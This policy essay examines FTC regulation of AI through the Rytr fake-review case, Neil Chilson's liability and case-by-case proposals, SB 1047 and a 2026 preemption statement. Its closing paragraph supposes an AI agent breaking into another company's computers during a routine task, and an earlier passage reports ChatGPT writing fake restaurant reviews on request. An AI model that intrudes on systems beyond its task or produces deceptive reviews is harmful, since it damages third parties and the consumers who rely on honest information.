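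The new majority overstated its case at least once, when it wrote that the original complaint had acknowledged honest uses for the tool, including making an editable first draft. In the paragraph it cited, the old majority had accused Rytr only of producing "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort". No court ruled on either reading of the law. Ferguson had voted against the case twice before he led the Commission that cancelled it, so the reversal is weak evidence that the original theory was wrong.

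### What Chilson's proposals would mean for these cases

In his April 2025 testimony, Chilson asked Congress to limit the liability of developers of general-purpose AI models when third parties misuse them. He also wanted the law to separate the liability of companies that develop models from that of companies that deploy them in particular applications. He thought clearer rules and less risk of lawsuits would encourage startups to enter the market. These were proposals for new legislation, and he didn't present them as what Section 5 already required.

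The rest of this comparison is inference. Neither proposal would protect DoNotPay or the three online-shop businesses, because the FTC accused each of misleading people about its own service, and no third party had misused anything. If DoNotPay's chatbot ran on another company's model, Chilson's approach would protect that developer from liability for advertisements it didn't write. His support for using fraud law case by case also fits all four cases well.

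Rytr is harder to classify, but on the most natural reading of Chilson's distinction, it deployed a specific application, regardless of the underlying model. It had built a separate form for reviews, named it and advertised it, so the protection for general-purpose developers wouldn't apply. Rytr could still argue that it sold a general-purpose writing tool, since every subscription covered all 43 uses and nobody could buy the review feature alone.

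Chilson might not have supported the case. He told the podcast that the FTC had traditionally asked whether conduct injures consumers or harms competition. There was little evidence of injury in this case. His written testimony also didn't address whether a developer would keep its protection after learning that a customer was using its model for fraud, the central question in Ferguson's dissent.

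Consumer Reports similarly distinguished Rytr from ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote ten fake five-star reviews of a restaurant in Washington when the group asked for them. The group still thought the legal analysis was different, because OpenAI can't easily anticipate every misuse of such a broad product, and restrictions might also block good uses. But it wanted OpenAI to take at least some precautions, and a broad liability shield might remove one reason to take them.

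There is a good practical argument for holding a company like Rytr responsible. Writing thousands of different, believable reviews used to take a lot of work, but at $29 a month, the subscriber with 39,200 reviews paid less than a tenth of a cent for each. The FTC can't realistically trace every fake review to the person who posted it, but it can take action against one supplier. Consumer Reports cited a precedent, the FTC's successful lawsuit against Qchex, which let customers create cheques on any bank account without verifying that they controlled it. Qchex's service also had honest uses, but in that case the fraud had already happened.

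Rytr was not the only source of cheap reviews, which weakens the argument. Anyone who lost access to its feature could use ChatGPT instead, as Consumer Reports' own experiment showed. The FTC also could have started with Rytr's 24 heaviest users, who had generated at least 240,000 reviews between them, rather than suing Rytr or pursuing every user.

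## How far the FTC's authority should reach

The Rytr order applied to one company, but two years earlier Khan's FTC had begun considering a rule on how businesses across the economy handle data about people. It issued an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which an agency uses to seek comments before drafting a rule. In the notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), the FTC asked how common harmful data practices were and what it should do about them. It also asked about algorithms, including whether companies should have to certify that their automated decisions met a standard of accuracy. Khan left office without turning the notice into a proposed rule.

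### Objections to "commercial surveillance"

Chilson commented on the notice with Jim Harper, who described their comment in the Washington Examiner's *The Federal Trade Commission's misbegotten look at 'commercial surveillance'*. They disliked the term "commercial surveillance", which the FTC used to cover collecting, analysing, keeping and selling consumer data. They pointed out that this definition includes a shop writing down an address to send a parcel, and argued that nearly everything it covers is legal and "necessary for commerce to occur".

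This was partly a legal point, because the FTC needs evidence that an unfair or deceptive practice is prevalent before it can propose a rule against it. It is easy to show that companies collect data, but that doesn't establish how many of them do it unfairly. Harper and Chilson thought the loaded premise would keep commenters from building the focused record the law requires. They were right that the term was far too broad for a rule, but it was less of a problem in a notice meant to identify which practices to single out.

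They also argued that "surveillance" implies domination, when consumers have power too and can take their money elsewhere. That power works against a shop but works badly against a data broker, which may sell the location of someone who was never its customer.

Harper and Chilson wanted the FTC to work on privacy, but to start again and say which interest it was protecting, since "privacy" can mean anything from financial security to peace and quiet. They asked it to bring back a staff report on the comments, a step it had dropped soon after Khan arrived, and to look at governments that buy commercial data for law enforcement. The article's comparison with the watch committees of the French Reign of Terror is Harper's own.

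Chilson also filed other comments, some of which he produced with an AI text generator. In the podcast episode *Neil Chilson on FTC Rulemaking & AI*, Frye says Chilson did this to express concern about how regulation might affect the development of AI tools. The comment period closed in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The notice gave Chilson some grounds for worry, though the link to training data here is an inference. The FTC had asked whether to limit companies to using data for the purpose they collected it for. A text generator learns from huge amounts of writing, much of it by or about identifiable people, and its developer can't list in advance everything users will ask it to do. A strict limit could have made training very difficult. But the FTC had only asked the question, and a rule could have exempted public text.

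### What Chilson took from the end of Chevron

In November 2024 Chilson proposed a different way to regulate in *The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case*. He wrote it for *Congress after Chevron*, a Foundation for American Innovation collection on how Congress should respond to Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, the Supreme Court decision that June that overturned a 1984 precedent known as Chevron. According to the collection's foreword, a judge applying Chevron first asked whether Congress had settled the question in the statute. If it hadn't, the judge had to accept the agency's interpretation as long as it was permissible.

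Suppose a statute lets an agency regulate "automated credit decisions" without defining them, and the agency decides that this includes a chatbot that only advises a loan officer. Under Chevron, a judge who found the phrase ambiguous had to accept that reading if it was reasonable, even if another seemed better. Now the judge chooses the best reading. The change was a large loss for agencies, which ProMarket reports had won almost 95% of the time when appeals courts found a statute ambiguous and deferred to them.

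The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024) points out that courts must still defer heavily to agencies in many areas after the ruling, including on their findings of fact.

Chilson's *The Post-Chevron Case for More Case-by-Case* starts with a problem that the end of Chevron deference creates for Congress, which can no longer pass a vague law and trust the agency's reading to survive in court. He proposes that Congress make more use of adjudication, the case-by-case method that the FTC uses in consumer protection. Using the FTC's enforcement history as his case study, he argues that this would make Congress's intent clearer and still let agencies adapt. To the objections that the method leaves companies uncertain about the law and allows arbitrary enforcement, he responds with structural safeguards, closer oversight by Congress and robust judicial review.

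A general standard can make Congress's intent clearer, probably because Congress chooses the test and the agency only has to prove that the facts meet it. To win a case against the AI accountant, the FTC would have to show what the advertisements implied and whether customers could have caught the errors. Those are mostly questions of fact, on which courts still defer to the agency. If the FTC instead wrote a rule setting a maximum error rate for tax software, a court would first have to decide whether Congress had given the agency the power to set one.

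Chilson had made the practical half of this argument before, on The Federalist's podcast in May 2023. He said that the FTC had become the country's main privacy regulator under "a very general statute" because it worked through individual cases. He also said that written rules for an industry go out of date very quickly.

ProMarket also notes that the FTC rarely relied on Chevron. This partly helps Chilson, because an agency that managed without judicial deference is a good model for agencies that have just lost it. But it also means Loper Bright gave the FTC itself little new reason to prefer cases to rules, so his objections to the surveillance rule have to rest on other grounds.

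### California's SB 1047 and life under an FTC order

Chilson was much less comfortable with the consent orders that FTC cases tend to produce. In August 2024 he warned that SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California's legislature, resembled those orders and that officials could misuse it in the same way.

SB 1047's requirements were much closer to those in the FTC's big privacy settlements than to the Rytr order, which mainly banned one kind of service. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook required the company to run a privacy programme, pay for an outside assessment every two years, report serious data incidents within 30 days, and have Mark Zuckerberg certify compliance every quarter. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write and follow a safety protocol, make senior staff responsible for it, hire an outside auditor every year, send the state attorney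 general an annual statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The paperwork is similar in both cases because the company writes much of its own plan, and the government can then hold the company to it. In a plan that long, an official who dislikes the company can nearly always find a reason to keep asking questions.

House Republicans accused Khan's FTC of doing this to Twitter, which was under a privacy order when Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. The agency sent many demands for information, including one for the names of journalists given access to company records. Khan later defended the inquiry, telling Congress that Musk had directed staff to give outsiders a level of access that could have violated the order, and that employees had stopped it. The episode supports both sides, because an existing order let the FTC ask intrusive questions about a politically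 sensitive subject, but the agency also had a real privacy problem to ask about.

The likeness is weaker in other respects, in which SB 1047 was harsher than an FTC order. An FTC order binds one accused company that has agreed to it. SB 1047 would have applied to every developer that spent over $100 million training a model above a set amount of computing power, whether or not the developer had done anything wrong. The bill also had no end date, whereas FTC orders usually expire.

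The bill was milder in other respects. It dealt with catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. The attorney general would have had to sue to enforce it, and the largest fines depended on actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The FTC can seek penalties for breaches of an order even when nobody is hurt. Legislators also debated the bill in public, whereas the FTC negotiates an order with a company in private and publishes it for comment afterwards.

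Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so we don't know how California would have used it. Dechert, a law firm, called it the most sweeping and controversial of four AI measures that reached Newsom. He signed the other three.

### Settlements without judges

The warning about SB 1047 fits awkwardly with the essay. If consent orders are so easy to misuse, a method that produces many of them needs strong safeguards, and judicial review can't provide much protection. A company that thinks the FTC is wrong may still settle, and give up court review, because a lawsuit would cost more than the order.

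A competitor that read the final Rytr order might sensibly have removed its own review generator, but the FTC canceled the order a year later with no change in the law. If the FTC had adopted a rule instead, competitors would have had notice before it took effect, an industry group could have asked a court to strike it down, and the agency's new majority would have needed another proceeding to repeal it. Replacing rules with cases could therefore leave judges with less to review, the opposite of what Chilson wants. Shorter orders would help more than that change, as would a firm principle that a settlement with one company isn't guidance for others on what the law is.

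Some of the other objections come from Chilson's side of the debate. In *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine*, Lawson and Postell question whether the Constitution lets agencies make law through individual cases. Only four justices joined the opinion in the 1947 decision that agencies rely on for this power. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, where Chilson used to work, published the paper. Chilson would presumably reply that Congress should make the law and leave the agency to apply it, but a novel theory like the one against Rytr shows how quickly an agency can move from applying a standard to extending it.

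Like Chilson, Thayer considers Khan's FTC unorthodox, but in *If You’re Worried About Lina Khan, Then Support Specific Authority Bills* he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He wants Congress to give the agency narrower statutes on particular problems, such as how Apple and Google treat other companies' apps. This is a serious challenge to Chilson, because the flexibility he praises in Section 5 also gave Khan room to try new theories.

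Khan's FTC argued for rules in its notice on commercial surveillance, saying that enforcement alone might not protect consumers because the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation. A company can therefore try a doubtful practice, profit from it, and stop when the FTC objects. AdExchanger's *Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter Clears the Air About the FTC's Scary Rulemaking Process* adds that the country had no national privacy standard, and that waiting for Congress to set one could take a very long time.

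Four researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI went further in *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rulemaking* (Gilbert, Carroll et al., 2022), arguing that lawsuits over isolated harms miss the persistent effects of AI systems on whole populations. They wanted the FTC to act before harms occurred if it could foresee them from how a system works. For example, a video app might learn to hold attention by making millions of people slightly more anxious. No single user would have much of a complaint, and the company might never have made a false claim.

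Chilson told the podcast that Americans "deal with the problems as they come up", and that people who tried to prevent every problem "would never leave the house". He thought advance regulation was more justified where AI could physically hurt people, as in cars and medical devices, though he suspected that regulators in those areas were already too cautious.

His answer works well for harms that are easy to see, like the money people lost on Ascend's online shops. It works poorly for the video app, because the problem might never come up in a form that anyone could sue over. But a rule might not solve this either, because the FTC would still have to show that the practice was unfair, including that it caused substantial injury. If it couldn't prove this in a case, it would struggle to justify a rule. The researchers' argument better supports a new statute. The point about fines is stronger,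 although Congress could fix that by allowing penalties for first violations, without changing the rest of Chilson's method.

*Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), from TechFreedom, a think tank that opposed much of the FTC's plan, also preferred that the agency address more subjective harms through individual cases. It conceded that the FTC had "very rarely actually litigated such theories". Developing the law through cases would require the FTC to go to court more often.

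### The FTC's AI policy under Ferguson

Chilson supports a federal law that would preempt, or override, many state AI laws, which he sees as a growing burden on developers. In December 2025 President Trump tried to achieve part of this without Congress. Executive Order 14365 told the FTC to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in IAPP's *Can the FTC preempt state AI laws*). The FTC was to consult David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* gives the deadline as 11 March 2026.

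The order's theory is roughly that a state can force developers to deceive their users. The state tells developers to prevent discriminatory results, and a developer changes its model's answers to comply. If the original answers were accurate, users now get less accurate ones without knowing it. Under this theory, that is deception under Section 5, so federal law forbids what the state requires and overrides the state requirement.

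The FTC published a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the agency would use Section 5 against companies that distort a system's outputs to serve undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of giving users what they ask for or reasonably expect. The executive order had singled out Colorado's AI law as an example of the problem, but Colorado had revised the law by the time the FTC published its proposed statement.

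Critics attacked both halves of the proposal. The International Center for Law & Economics, which generally favours markets over regulation, knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey both it and the FTC Act. One reason may be that the proposal lets a developer avoid liability by clearly disclosing that its system puts other goals ahead of accuracy, so the developer could follow the state law without deceiving anyone. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* concluded that the agency had barely argued for preemption but had adopted a fairly aggressive theory of deception.

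That theory worried defenders of free speech. In Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026), Keith Fentonmiller complained that the FTC hadn't identified one deceived consumer or false advertisement, and argued that what the agency called "steering" was what the Supreme Court calls editing. He recalled that in 2004 the FTC refused to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising, because doing so would have required judging the news itself. The EFF, a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed that some state laws raise free-speech problems but urged the commission to show restraint about its own authority.

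Chilson is not known to have commented on the proposed statement, but his earlier work mostly weighs against it. In his Senate testimony on election advertising, *The Integral Role of AI Tools in Modern Political Discourse*, Chilson (2023) praised the FTC's deception standard for being technology neutral. He said it had worked from the agency's first internet privacy case in 1998 to a 2023 case about misleading AI claims. He also said the standard "would be unconstitutional if applied to political advertising", and that fully protected speech deserves the same protection whatever technology produced it. A chatbot's answer about immigration is both a commercial product and a political statement, and the FTC would have to decide whether it was accurate.

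Disclosure wouldn't solve the problem. Chilson warned the senators that if nearly every advertisement had to carry an AI label, viewers would learn nothing from it. All developers train their models for some goals besides accuracy, such as politeness or refusing dangerous requests, so notices disclosing this steering could become just as common and useless.

Part of the proposal does fit his views. He told the podcast in 2023 that AI that generates content should work the way companies promise. The FTC could bring an ordinary deception case against a developer that advertised a politically neutral chatbot but secretly trained it to favour one party, or against one whose shopping assistant hid that brands paid for its recommendations. Neither case requires the FTC to presume what all chatbot users expect. His support for a federal law also doesn't commit him to using the FTC to override state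 laws. Congress can override them by saying so, while the FTC has to find a conflict between those laws and a ban on deception that dates from 1938.

Ferguson took a different line in September 2026, warning that responsibility for a "rogue" AI lies with the humans behind it, not the tool (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Khan had made a similar point two weeks earlier. *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026) presented her view that the government doesn't need new laws to go after the heads of AI companies, with a 1934 Supreme Court decision against a "race to the bottom" as one example.

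Chilson has no known response to Ferguson's warning either. He would probably accept the principle, since he wants existing law to apply to AI, but the principle doesn't settle which humans are responsible. If a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's computers while doing a routine task, either the developer that trained the model or the company that deployed it could be responsible. The liability limits Chilson proposed to Congress wouldn't decide between the two, because those limits concern misuse by third parties, and nobody misused the agent in this case.
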